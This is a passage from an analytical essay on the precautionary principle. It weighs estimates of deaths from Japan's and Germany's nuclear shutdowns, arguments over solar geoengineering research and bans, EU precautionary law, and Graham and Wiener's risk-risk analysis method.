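The calculation also attributes the whole price rise to the shutdown. Prices rose by 15% even in Chugoku, and oil was expensive in 2012 because of unrest in the Middle East, so some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. But the calculation also leaves out deaths from air pollution and counts only each year's new price rise, although the earlier rises persisted, which lowers the estimate. The true number could therefore be well above or below 4,500.

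People also used less electricity because the government ran campaigns asking them to save it. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and periods with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, especially on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among the elderly. This is several times the toll from prices. These deaths are also easier to avoid without restarting a reactor, since a government can ask people to save electricity without encouraging elderly people to switch off their cooling in a heatwave.

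### What this says about the precautionary principle

Neidell and colleagues had earlier circulated their paper under a title about extreme weather and energy prices. In the October 2019 version, they warned against the precautionary principle in the title and concluded that applying it "caused more harm than good". The *Journal of Health Economics* published the paper in 2021 as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, with a new abstract that did not name the principle.

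The economists also changed their definition of the precautionary principle. In 2019 they took it to mean that an activity should not go ahead while its dangers are poorly understood. In the 2022 revision of *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, they use a European Commission wording under which authorities "may take protective measures" before a risk is fully apparent. They had also written that nearly all the reasons behind the anti-nuclear movement were rooted in the principle, but in the revision they wrote only that several of the reasons for abandoning nuclear power were rooted in it.

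A precautionary rule that permits authorities to act is easier to defend than one that requires them to. The permissive rule does not require them to close every reactor, so a harmful closure does not refute it. A rule requiring action against any poorly understood danger would also have applied to the replacement fuel. This is Sunstein's paralysis objection, which does not depend on death statistics.

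It is also unclear whether Japan was applying the precautionary principle at all. According to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*, the reactors stopped for mandatory inspections, and the nuclear regulator then asked the companies to meet new safety standards before restarting them. Inspecting reactors after a meltdown is a response to a demonstrated danger, and almost any safety policy would require it. The decision to keep so many of them closed for years is more debatable.

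The study is better evidence about how people apply precaution. Neidell and colleagues suggest that the public and politicians noticed the accident's victims because everyone knew what had caused their deaths. Nobody can point to anyone who died because electricity was expensive, since those deaths appear only in statistics. Sunstein made a similar argument about vivid dangers, and Neidell and colleagues estimate how many deaths people overlooked.

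### Germany's phase-out and air pollution

Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for decades. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a plan to close all the reactors by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest ones into the 2030s, but returned to a 2022 deadline within weeks of the Fukushima accident.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of closing ten German reactors between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions. They ran the model with and without the closures and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out. They then estimated the health effects of the additional pollution.

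The economists found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The shutdown cost Germany about $12 billion a year, and over 70% of that was the value placed on deaths from air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year. These numbers imply that they valued each death at more than $7 million. Using a lower value would reduce the cost without changing the number of deaths. The figures come from a working paper, and the cost was lower in the version later published in a journal.

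Jarvis and colleagues also looked at two benefits of closing reactors: a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store. They report that even the largest estimates of these benefits are far below $12 billion a year. Even so, more than 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

### Kharecha and Hansen's global estimate

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen had already made a much broader estimate in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013). They calculated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900.

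For each terawatt-hour of electricity, enough to supply a few hundred thousand homes for a year, they assumed 28.7 deaths from coal, 2.8 from gas and 0.074 from nuclear power. They also assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all the electricity that reactors produced, with about 95% coming from coal. Nearly all of their estimate of prevented deaths is therefore the world's nuclear output multiplied by the death rate for coal.

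That death rate is very uncertain, with a range of 7 to 114 deaths per terawatt-hour, so the true total could be about four times lower or higher. The estimate also leaves out non-fatal illness, deaths from climate change and any effects of the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear power still causes far fewer deaths than coal anywhere in that range, but it is harder to say whether coal is the right comparison.

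### What would have replaced the reactors?

Japan had little choice about how to replace its nuclear power in 2011. Nobody can build enough wind farms in a few months to supply a quarter of a country's electricity, so power companies restarted old, often idle fossil plants. Over a longer period, the harm from a shutdown depends on what else the country could have done.

Estimates of the deaths caused by a shutdown depend on what it is compared with. Kharecha and Sato (2019), in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, report that Japan generated an additional 155 terawatt-hours from coal and 633 from gas between 2011 and 2017, compared with 2010. At 12 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.77 for gas, that comes to about 2,300 deaths. They also estimate that Japan could have prevented up to 21,000 deaths if it had reduced coal generation instead of nuclear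 by the same amount.

Both figures describe the same shutdown, but the larger one includes the benefit of closing coal plants that Japan was running before the accident and might have kept running even without the shutdown. It is a fair measure of a missed opportunity, but calling it the number of deaths the shutdown caused would be misleading.

| Estimate | Compared with | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
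| Neidell and colleagues, Japan 2011–14 | No rise in electricity prices | 1,280 in 21 cities, over 4,500 nationally |
| He and Tanaka, Japan 2011–15 | No energy-saving campaigns | 7,710 a year |
| Kharecha and Sato, Japan 2011–17 | Coal and gas output at 2010 levels | 2,300 |
| Kharecha and Sato, Japan 2011–17 | Cutting coal instead of nuclear | 21,000 |
| Kharecha and Sato, Germany 2011–17 | Cutting coal instead of nuclear | 4,600 |
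| Jarvis and colleagues, Germany | No phase-out | 1,100 a year |

The choice of comparison is even more disputed for Germany. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112 gigawatts. A supporter of the phase-out could say that wind and solar replaced the reactors. Jarvis and colleagues would answer that if the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar plants would have replaced coal instead. This is right if Germany would have built those plants anyway. If closing the reactors sped up the building of renewables, some of that growth is a benefit of the phase-out, and the estimate of 1,100 deaths a year is too high. The model can't be used to test this because it takes renewable output as given.

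Under the plan from 2000, all the reactors would have closed by 2022 even without Fukushima. Compared with that plan, the 2011 decision mainly brought some closures forward, and it caused fewer deaths than a comparison with no phase-out suggests.

Another reply came from Cem Özdemir, then co-chair of Germany's Green Party, who blamed the way the government carried out the phase-out. In Planetizen's *Germany, Japan Increase Coal Burning Post Fukushima*, he complains that half of the government did not believe in the policy and that nobody had ever agreed on a "master plan" for changing the electricity supply. This is a reasonable defence of phasing out nuclear power in principle, but a weaker defence of starting before such a plan existed, because people still breathed the smoke that resulted from the way the policy was carried out.

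Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues objected in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (2013) that energy efficiency and renewables could do more in the near term than nuclear power, which they said saves lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of weapons proliferation. They also thought Kharecha and Hansen had underestimated cancers from radiation. Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (2013) that wind and solar power vary with the weather and so cannot replace plants that run continuously. They pointed to Germany, where coal burning had risen after the closures, and warned that the extra emissions could become substantial.

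Later figures partly support each side. Coal's share of German electricity fell from 44% in 2010 to 37% in 2017, and renewables reached a third, so the rise in coal burning was temporary. But if renewables can replace either kind of plant, a country can choose which to close first, and closing a reactor while coal plants are still running means burning coal it could have avoided. Supporters of closing reactors first therefore have to argue that nuclear accidents are a greater danger than coal smoke.

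Neidell and colleagues note that wind and solar power in Japan cost 2 to 2.5 times as much to generate as nuclear power in 2014. Replacing the reactors with renewables would have kept the air cleaner, but it might have raised electricity prices further and led to more deaths from cold.

### Do these deaths answer the worry about accidents?

Opponents of nuclear power fear a rare disaster, and a few years of death statistics cannot show how likely one is. Jarvis and colleagues' comparison with accident costs does not fully address this concern either, because it depends on an estimate of the probability of an accident, which a cautious person distrusts.

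Without choosing an accident probability, we can still calculate how deadly the reactors would have had to be for the closures to save lives overall. If the German closures caused 1,100 deaths a year, the ten reactors would have had to cause at least that many a year on average. At Fukushima's toll of 1,362 deaths, that would take an accident about every 15 months. If the annual chance of a major accident was 1%, the accident would have had to kill 110,000 people; if it was 0.1%, 1.1 million.

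These numbers are far beyond anything in the historical record. Kharecha and Hansen cite a United Nations assessment that conclusively attributes 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl. Others think the true number is much higher, because small doses spread over many people may cause cancers that nobody can trace. But even several thousand deaths would be far too few to change the result. A defender of the closures would need to show that German reactors could plausibly have an accident many times worse than Chernobyl, or give great weight to harms other than death, such as lost land and homes.

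Someone who follows maximin, judging options only by their worst outcome, might still prefer to close the reactors, but must also consider the worst outcome of burning fossil fuels. For one country, the effect on the climate is small. Kharecha and Sato estimate that Japan's extra coal and gas released 480 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over seven years, about as much as the country emits from energy use in five months. For the whole world, Kharecha and Hansen estimated that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels would add 80 to 240 billion tonnes by 2050. They put the safe limit for all fossil emissions from 2012 to 2050 at about 500 billion tonnes. They called their projections upper limits, since renewables could replace some of the reactors. Nuclear power therefore comes closest to a symmetric case when the decision is about the world's energy supply. A single country deciding whether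 to close its reactors is mostly comparing a possible disaster with a steady loss of life.

### Who is responsible for the evacuation deaths?

Neidell and colleagues attribute nearly all the accident's deaths to the evacuation rather than to radiation, but the evacuation was itself a precaution. Counting its 1,232 deaths against the reactor makes the accident about as deadly as higher prices were in the 21 cities. Counting them against excessive caution instead lowers the reactor's toll to 130 and roughly doubles the toll of precaution.

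How to count evacuation deaths depends on the decision. For a government deciding whether to run reactors, they are part of the harm from an accident, because officials will almost certainly evacuate people after one. For officials deciding how to respond to a leak, the deaths count against evacuating, at least those that a smaller or better organised evacuation would have avoided. Analysts can properly count the same death in both calculations, but not on both sides of either one.

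The projection of 130 radiation deaths is uncertain. Mark Jacobson, the energy researcher who co-wrote it, gives a range of 15 to 1,300 in a comment quoted in *Science Controversies and Print Edition Limitations*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. At the top of that range, the accident's toll, including deaths from the evacuation, would be about 2,500. This is well above the estimate for the 21 cities but below the national estimate of 4,500.

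### Restarts and closures by 2026

Japan has been reopening its reactors slowly. Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) counts 15 that have restarted since the earthquake. The latest is reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The plant belongs to TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the reactor is helping to meet heavy demand for electricity during a global oil crisis. But the plant's spent fuel pools will be full in five years, and Japan has no viable plan for permanent disposal of the waste.

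Some of the conditions attached to the restart are running late. Niigata, the plant's prefecture, had asked the national government for better evacuation routes and shelters. According to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026), by November work was not complete at any of the 88 places on the evacuation roads, and it had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters. Given how many people died in the Fukushima evacuation, better routes and shelters may be among the most valuable precautions available, and they do not require burning more coal. Reactor 7 at the same plant will start more than a year late because TEPCO is behind schedule on a facility to protect it against terrorist attacks, as Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports.

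Germany, by contrast, closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months after the original deadline. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. Japan could reverse its costly shutdown because it had left most of its reactors standing. Kharecha and Sato counted 42 on standby, with 85% of the pre-accident capacity. Germany's shutdown is becoming harder to reverse as workers dismantle the plants.

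## Solar geoengineering: is refusing to do research the cautious choice?

Economists could estimate the harm from closing reactors because countries had run reactors for decades. No country has used solar geoengineering, so the argument is largely about whether anyone should study it. In the invented case, most of the decision rules favoured doing research first because research never ended in catastrophe. Opponents of geoengineering research deny that the same is true of geoengineering, because they think the research is itself a step towards disaster.

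### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where within about a month it would form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter sunlight back into space. *Solar Geoengineering* (Parson and Keith, 2024) puts the share of sunlight scattered at around 1%. Sulphur pollution near the ground already cools the planet a little, but it lasts only a few days. Droplets in the stratosphere last more than a year and a half, so the same cooling would take about a hundredth as much sulphur.

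Volcanoes do this naturally, as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. Climate models consistently show that doing it deliberately would lower the average global temperature. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, cite a review of modelling studies which found that nearly all regions would be closer to their past climate than in a warming world without it. The effect on rainfall is much less certain. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that for some regions the models differ even on whether rainfall would rise or fall.

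The droplets also fall out of the air, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling. If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming the droplets had masked would return quickly. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide would keep acidifying the oceans.

### Crutzen's backup plan and Gardiner's objection

In 1965, the first scientific report on climate change to a US president considered only one response, making the planet more reflective. By the late 1980s, governments were discussing only emissions cuts, and some scientists feared that even mentioning an alternative would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

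Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, reopened the subject in a 2006 essay. He argued that scientists should study sulphur injection despite its environmental risks, because the world might need it if other measures fell short. He was particularly concerned about clean-air laws, since removing sulphur pollution from the lower atmosphere also removes its cooling effect. He hoped nobody would have to use the technique, but wanted it ready as a precaution in case the alternative was worse. Some scientists opposed publishing the essay because they feared how the public would react.

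Stephen Gardiner, who proposed the conditions for using maximin, criticised this "lesser evil" reasoning. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, summarises his claim that geoengineering might be wrong even if it were the only alternative to a climate catastrophe and would do less harm. Gardiner objects partly because the generation preparing the lesser evil could still prevent the emergency by cutting its emissions.

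Freiman argues only that if people really are forced to choose, they should take the less harmful option. He adds that those who prepare a backup need not share the blame for the emergency, since they may have campaigned for emissions cuts and expected to lose.

The two philosophers are partly talking about different times, since Freiman's argument applies once the emergency has come and Gardiner's applies now, while there is still time to avoid it. Gardiner's point is strongest against large emitters, who could do a great deal to prevent the emergency and would be preparing for their own failure to do so. It is much weaker against a small country threatened by rising seas, which could cut its emissions to zero and still face the same choice.

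### Lock-in, weaker emissions cuts and conflict

In *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, the legal scholars Davies and Vinders (2025) group the objections to research under three headings. All three concern how politicians and the public would respond to the research, rather than the physical danger of experiments, which scientists can make too small to affect the climate.

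Opponents of research first fear lock-in. Once scientists, agencies and companies have invested years in a technique, they may press for its use, and governments may find it hard to refuse. Supporters reply that research makes ill-informed use less likely. Research can also produce reasons to hold back. For example, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* mentions modelling in which aerosol injection left a possible "warming hole" over the North Atlantic. Opponents have also stopped several experiments, so research has not led easily to use so far. But those were university projects, and a company whose investors are paid only if governments buy its product has a stronger reason to push for use.

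The second fear is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when something seems to offer protection. If voters believe that technology will solve climate change, they may lose interest in cutting emissions. This would be dangerous because rising carbon dioxide would require more and more injection, which nobody could continue indefinitely. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), a newsletter, reports that George David Banks, a former energy adviser to President Trump, has already made the kind of argument opponents expect, urging Republicans to support research into an "insurance policy" that would temporarily allow continued use of fossil fuels.

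Davies and Vinders compare this with refusing to study a lung cancer treatment because it might discourage smokers from quitting. Governments pay for both cancer research and anti-smoking campaigns, and they could likewise keep emissions targets legally separate from geoengineering. Parson and Keith note that people raised the same fear about adapting to climate change and removing carbon dioxide from the air, both of which are now part of climate policy. Freiman also cites work suggesting that the opposite effect is possible, because countries that fear someone else's geoengineering may agree to deeper emissions cuts. He thinks it is too early to say which would happen. Banks's pitch shows that politicians will use the technology to defend fossil fuels, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have supported cutting them.

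Finally, opponents fear conflict. A country that suffers a drought after its neighbour starts spraying may treat the spraying as an attack, whether or not it caused the drought. Even research could provoke a hostile response, as weapons programmes do before any weapon is ready. Davies and Vinders reply that governments could negotiate about future use while the research goes on.

Evidence on this point is mixed. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature. That finding is more reassuring about a lone billionaire than about rivalry between major powers. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies that the British research agency funded on how governments might negotiate over climate cooling. In these studies, strategic competition and sovereignty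 tended to outweigh concern for the climate, and negotiators often overlooked scientific experts.

### Parson's argument for symmetric precaution

In *Geoengineering*, a short article published in *Science* in 2021, the legal scholar Edward Parson argued that opponents of research apply precaution to only one side of the choice. His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Rejecting an activity because of harms that might follow from it is an extreme form of precaution.
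2. Extreme precaution can be justified when the possible harm is serious, nobody can reduce it, and people know that the alternative is acceptable.
3. Without geoengineering research, the alternative is a future of uncertain but possibly severe climate change. The other responses may fall short, and building them at the necessary speed and scale carries dangers of its own.
4. Refusing to do research may not prevent use. A government in a crisis might use the technology anyway, in a cruder and more dangerous form.
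5. Extreme precaution therefore does not justify blocking the research.

Step 2 closely resembles Gardiner's own conditions for maximin, and Parson is right that a warming world does not meet them.

Step 3 needs more care. Refusing to do research makes people worse off only if other measures fail, the technology would have helped, and the missing research would have made the difference. Each of these is plausible, but the danger of refusing research is less direct than the danger of climate change, and evidence about how bad warming could be is not enough to establish that refusing research is dangerous.

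Parson also complains that nobody can refute the claim that research "could" lead to reckless use, because the route runs through politics. But nobody can refute step 4 either, the claim that a desperate government could use the technology without research. By Steel's consistency test, if a plausible political route to catastrophe is enough to forbid research, it is also enough to forbid a ban on research. That defeats the precautionary case for a ban, but it does not support Parson's further conclusion that suppressing research will probably make the harms that opponents fear more likely. For that, he would need evidence about how governments behave in a crisis, and the article contains none.

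His proposals are more cautious than his conclusion. He wants public research programmes with limits on the size of field experiments, regular reassessment and broad consultation with citizens.

### The case for a non-use agreement

In 2022 a group of academics called for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, and hundreds of researchers signed in support. According to Parson and Keith, who oppose the agreement, it would rule out deployment, public research funding, patents, outdoor experiments of any size and discussion in international institutions.

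The best argument for such an agreement starts from the fact that small experiments can't show what decades of injection would do to the monsoon. O'Loughlin and Visioni, who favour some experiments, accept that these can't resolve most large-scale uncertainties. An earlier call for a ban, *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* (Fuhr, 2017), says that nobody can fully know the effects before deployment. A government would therefore have to take the most important risk, deployment itself, without the knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

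Research can make the technology easier to use, and scientists cannot control who uses it. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann made this point in a 2025 letter to the *Guardian*, warning that small trials might develop a tool for "Musk, Trump or Putin". There is also no agreement on who would decide whether to use it, or on what terms, even though the flights might have to continue through wars and changes of government. If research will yield more capability than knowledge, and no institution is fit to control that capability, it is safer not to develop it. A ban is also easier to agree on before companies and armed forces depend on the technology.

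This is a serious reply to Parson because it explains why research might not be the harmless third option that the decision rules favour. It is strongest against engineering, such as designing aircraft and nozzles, and weaker against computer modelling, which can reveal dangers without bringing anyone much closer to deployment. The bar on discussion in international institutions is the hardest part to defend, because if the main danger is that nobody can govern the technology, preventing governments from discussing it together makes that danger worse.

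The argument also depends on nobody needing the technology badly enough to use it anyway. A non-use agreement protects people only while governments keep to it, and they would be most tempted to break it in the kind of emergency Crutzen had in mind.

### Cancelled experiments and the state of research in 2026

The best-known outdoor test, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, never took place. Researchers at Harvard University proposed it in 2014. They planned to release particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and then steer their instruments back through the plume. *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, from SRM360, a website about the field, says that the team planned to launch from Kiruna in Sweden in 2021 but the Swedish government cancelled the flight. Opposition from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, may have been part of the reason.

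Proposed outdoor experiments would release as little as a few hundred grams of material, with a negligible effect on the climate. They could show how particles form and clump together, which affects where the particles travel and how much sunlight they reflect. Current models represent these processes only roughly. SRM360 reports that governance experts have suggested people object to the symbolic step of taking the research outdoors.

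Two other tests ended for different reasons. In 2012 a British team planned to spray water from a balloon through a kilometre-long hose, but cancelled the test after it emerged that two of the researchers held a related patent. In June 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington test related to cloud brightening, in which the team sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier.

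Public funding has since increased. ARIA's £56.8 million programme makes it the largest public funder in the field, and the programme's first 21 projects included five outdoor experiments. The agency requires a published environmental assessment and consultation with people living near the site. It prohibits toxic releases, and the effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences counts 26 projects running from 2026 to 2029.

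Private companies have fewer such obligations. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust Solutions has raised $75 million since 2023. The company, which hopes to sell its system to governments, disclosed in May 2026 that its particles would be made of silica. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* describes earlier tests that Stardust had kept from the public. Stardust called them equipment checks and reportedly has no current plans for outdoor experiments. A smaller firm, Make Sunsets, has released more than 200 balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them. The German broadcaster DW reports that Mexico responded by banning solar geoengineering above its territory.

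Since 2023, legislators in 38 US states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both (University of Houston, 2026). Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have enacted bans. Some of the bills draw on the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* argues that such laws would remove a possible defence against climate tipping points, the same kind of reversal as Parson's. There may be better reasons for a ban than its sponsors give, but a fear of secret spraying would not meet any reasonable plausibility threshold.

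Scientists are also organising more openly. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, though they remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) lists 45 research activities needed to decide whether anyone could ever use aerosol injection responsibly, a question she writes that nobody can answer after six decades. Supporters of research can blame this on a lack of money and planning, while opponents can take it as a sign that research will never answer it.

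### How European law would handle the dispute

International law provides little guidance. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. Fuhr calls this a de facto moratorium, but Parson and Keith consider it a nonbinding statement of concern, and the decision's wording supports them. In November 2026, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* reported researchers' finding that precaution in international law weighs against using the technology.

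The European Union has a more developed body of law on precaution, because its treaties require it in environmental policy and its courts have interpreted that duty. Nobody has yet applied this law to research or to a symmetric case, where both acting and not acting carry risks. Davies and Vinders argue that it can handle both, and their argument has five parts.

A feared harm must first pass a plausibility threshold. Courts reject purely hypothetical fears, such as that something new might be dangerous, but they do not require anyone to quantify the risk. Davies and Vinders think that political dangers can count, and that the fears on both sides pass. It is uncertain whether research would lead to conflict or unpreparedness to disaster, but both fears draw on knowledge of how people and governments behave. They admit that this is debatable, since developing any weapon might start a war.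 If only evidence from physical science counted, all three objections to research would fail the threshold. The case for research would also be weaker, because it depends on predicting whether politicians will cut emissions.

Decision-makers must then survey what scientists know about the dangers of every option. The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle refers to the risks of "action and inaction". For geoengineering, that means examining what could go wrong if research goes ahead or doesn't, and later what could go wrong if the technology is used or isn't.

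Any restriction must also be proportionate: no stricter than necessary to reach the chosen level of safety. Before banning research because they fear moral hazard, officials must consider whether public information or separate emissions targets would be enough. They must also distinguish between types of research, because modelling the effects of aerosols carries different risks from building equipment to spray them.

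Decisions must also be provisional, with officials reviewing them as the evidence changes. Davies and Vinders call a permanent decision on research or deployment "both irrational and unlawful". This is awkward for supporters of non-use, because a ban that governments may lift is a weaker signal that emissions cuts are the only way forward. The requirement also rules out a promise to develop the technology whatever happens.

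Lastly, scientists can describe the dangers, but the courts largely leave elected governments to decide which risks to accept. The treaty duty to protect the environment sets an outer limit, so the EU could not dismiss a very serious danger merely to save money. In practice, the precautionary principle has usually allowed governments to be cautious but hardly ever required it. The Commission's communication also says that it can be prudent to assume the worst case when data are poor, but this dispute has two worst cases, so the advice has the same problem as maximin.

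### Did the EU's advisers look at only one side?

In 2024 the European Commission received two reports on solar geoengineering. Its chief scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, but would allow small, controlled experiments under the right conditions. A separate ethics group recommended a temporary moratorium on large experiments, to be kept under constant review.

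Davies and Vinders say that both reports applied precaution only to geoengineering. The scientific advisers examined what might happen if the world used it, but not what might happen if emissions stayed high and no technique was ready. Davies and Vinders think the advisers assumed it was safe to rely entirely on reaching low emissions because a world with low emissions would be safe. The ethics group acknowledged that a lack of large experiments limits understanding, but did not consider that delay might mean the technology comes too late.

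If that description is accurate, the criticism is correct. The Commission's own guidance requires considering inaction, and a review that leaves out half the dangers cannot show which option is safer. Davies and Vinders have an interest in the question, since a project on conditions for responsible geoengineering research helped fund their work, but their argument does not depend on favouring research.

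The mistake may have made little difference to the recommendations. Davies and Vinders themselves call the ethics group's conclusion "not radical", because most people think modelling and small tests should come first. A temporary moratorium on large experiments has almost no downside while nobody is ready to run one. The downside would be greater if large experiments took many years and an emergency came sooner than expected, so the missing half of the review is most relevant to how long the moratorium should last.

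The law therefore settles only how a government decides. After completing the whole survey, a government could lawfully fund balloon flights or stop at computer models. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. A government that expects the lower figure and distrusts its rivals has good reason to stop at models, while one that expects the higher figure has good reason to go further.

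## How risk-risk analysis is done, and how it can be tilted

European law requires officials to examine the dangers of every option, but it does not tell them how to weigh a failed monsoon against a heatwave. The best-known procedure for weighing such harms is risk-risk analysis, which the policy scholar John Graham and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener set out in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. It seems well suited to two-sided disputes because it compares the harms of acting with those of not acting. But the analysts' choices about which harms to include and what to assume about each can decide the result.

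### Graham and Wiener's method

The method has five steps:

1. Name the target risk, the danger that the measure should reduce.
2. List the countervailing risks that the measure would create, along with any side benefits.
3. Note who would bear each risk and who would gain.
4. Compare the risks by size, likelihood, kind of harm, timing and distribution.
5. Look for an option that lowers the target risk and the countervailing risks together.

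*Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022), a report that Wiener co-wrote, gives the example of airbags. Governments mandated airbags to protect adults in crashes, but the force and position of the early ones increased the risk of killing children. Carmakers then developed smarter airbags, and parents moved children to the back seat. These changes reduced both risks, so nobody had to decide how many adult lives saved would justify a child's death. Graham and Wiener call such an option a "risk superior" move.

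In the third step, they sort countervailing risks into four types, according to whether the harm is the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset: households avoid arsenic in tap water but drink more of it from private wells | Risk substitution: a cancer patient takes a drug that can damage the kidneys |
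| Other people | Risk transfer: airbags protect adults but endanger children | Risk transformation: closing a reactor protects its neighbours from an accident but exposes people elsewhere to coal smoke |

Risk offsets are the easiest to judge because an analyst can subtract one harm from the other. In a risk transformation, the analyst must compare different kinds of harm to different people. Converting every harm into money or years of life makes them comparable, but someone has to choose the conversion rates. Analysts must also decide how many indirect effects to trace, since studying each one takes time and money, and the decision may be due before they finish.

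### The 2022 report on solar geoengineering

The Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative commissioned Felgenhauer and colleagues to apply risk-risk analysis to solar geoengineering. Their target risk was the climate change that would remain after emissions cuts, carbon dioxide removal and adaptation. They compared a world that uses only those measures with one that also uses geoengineering.

The report summarises what climate models show for more than two dozen hazards. Geoengineering would probably reduce extremes of heat and rainfall and slow the melting of Greenland's ice, but it might not reverse the collapse of an ice sheet once it had begun. Soils could become drier in India and the Amazon. The models disagree so much about crops that the report expresses low confidence in any overall effect.

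The countervailing risks of solar geoengineering include acid deposition in unpolluted regions near the poles and a 25-to-50-year delay in the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. It might also lead to war, weaken emissions cuts or stop suddenly. The side benefits are small, such as hazier sunlight that might help some plants grow.

Who bears these risks depends partly on where the aircraft release the sulphur. Injecting it at a single point in the northern hemisphere could reduce monsoon rain there and increase it in the southern hemisphere, and injecting it in the south could do the reverse.

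To compare the risks, Felgenhauer and colleagues ask how the total changes as the amount of cooling increases. If *s* is the amount of cooling, the total is:

total risk(*s*) = remaining climate risk(*s*) + side risks(*s*)

They expect each extra unit of cooling to reduce climate risk by less than the one before, while most side risks keep growing. The amount that minimises total risk is therefore smaller than the amount that minimises climate risk alone. They suggest it may be a low to intermediate amount, used to limit peak warming while emissions cuts take effect, and this is their candidate for a risk superior option.

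This suggestion depends on how the side risks grow, which the report says nobody knows. Suppose that climate risk is 100 with no cooling, 60 with a little and 40 with a lot. If the side risks are 0, 10 and 50, the totals are 100, 70 and 90, so a little cooling is best. But Felgenhauer and colleagues think that the risk of conflict might rise steeply at first and then level off. The side risks might then be 0, 45 and 50, and the totals 100, 105 and 90. A little cooling would be the worst choice, because it would bring most of the danger of conflict for only part of the benefit. If the side risks are 0, 65 and 70, the totals are 100, 125 and 110, so it is best not to start.

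The report also charts the side risks by likelihood and severity, but describes their positions as "speculative estimates". The chart can help identify what to study next, but it cannot show whether the total risk would fall.

### Heat deaths against pollution deaths

In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) made the first quantitative comparison of this kind. They estimated how many temperature-related deaths geoengineering would prevent and compared this with an earlier estimate of how many deaths the sulphur would cause.

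Their main climate model simulated the climate of the 1990s, a world with twice as much carbon dioxide, and that world with 1.7% less sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 2.5°C, and reducing sunlight cooled it by 2.2°C. To estimate deaths, they used a statistical relationship between temperature and mortality that other researchers had estimated from records in 40 countries. It accounts for people's age, income and usual climate. They applied it to 24,378 regions, using the population and incomes that one standard scenario projects for 2080, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times to reflect uncertainty in the climate and the statistics.

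On average, each degree of cooling prevented about 4 deaths per 100,000 people a year. The estimate of deaths from sulphur injection came from a 2018 study of a scenario in which it cools the planet by 1°C in 2040. Deaths from fine particles, ground-level ozone and the extra ultraviolet light that a thinner ozone layer lets through came to about 0.3 per 100,000.

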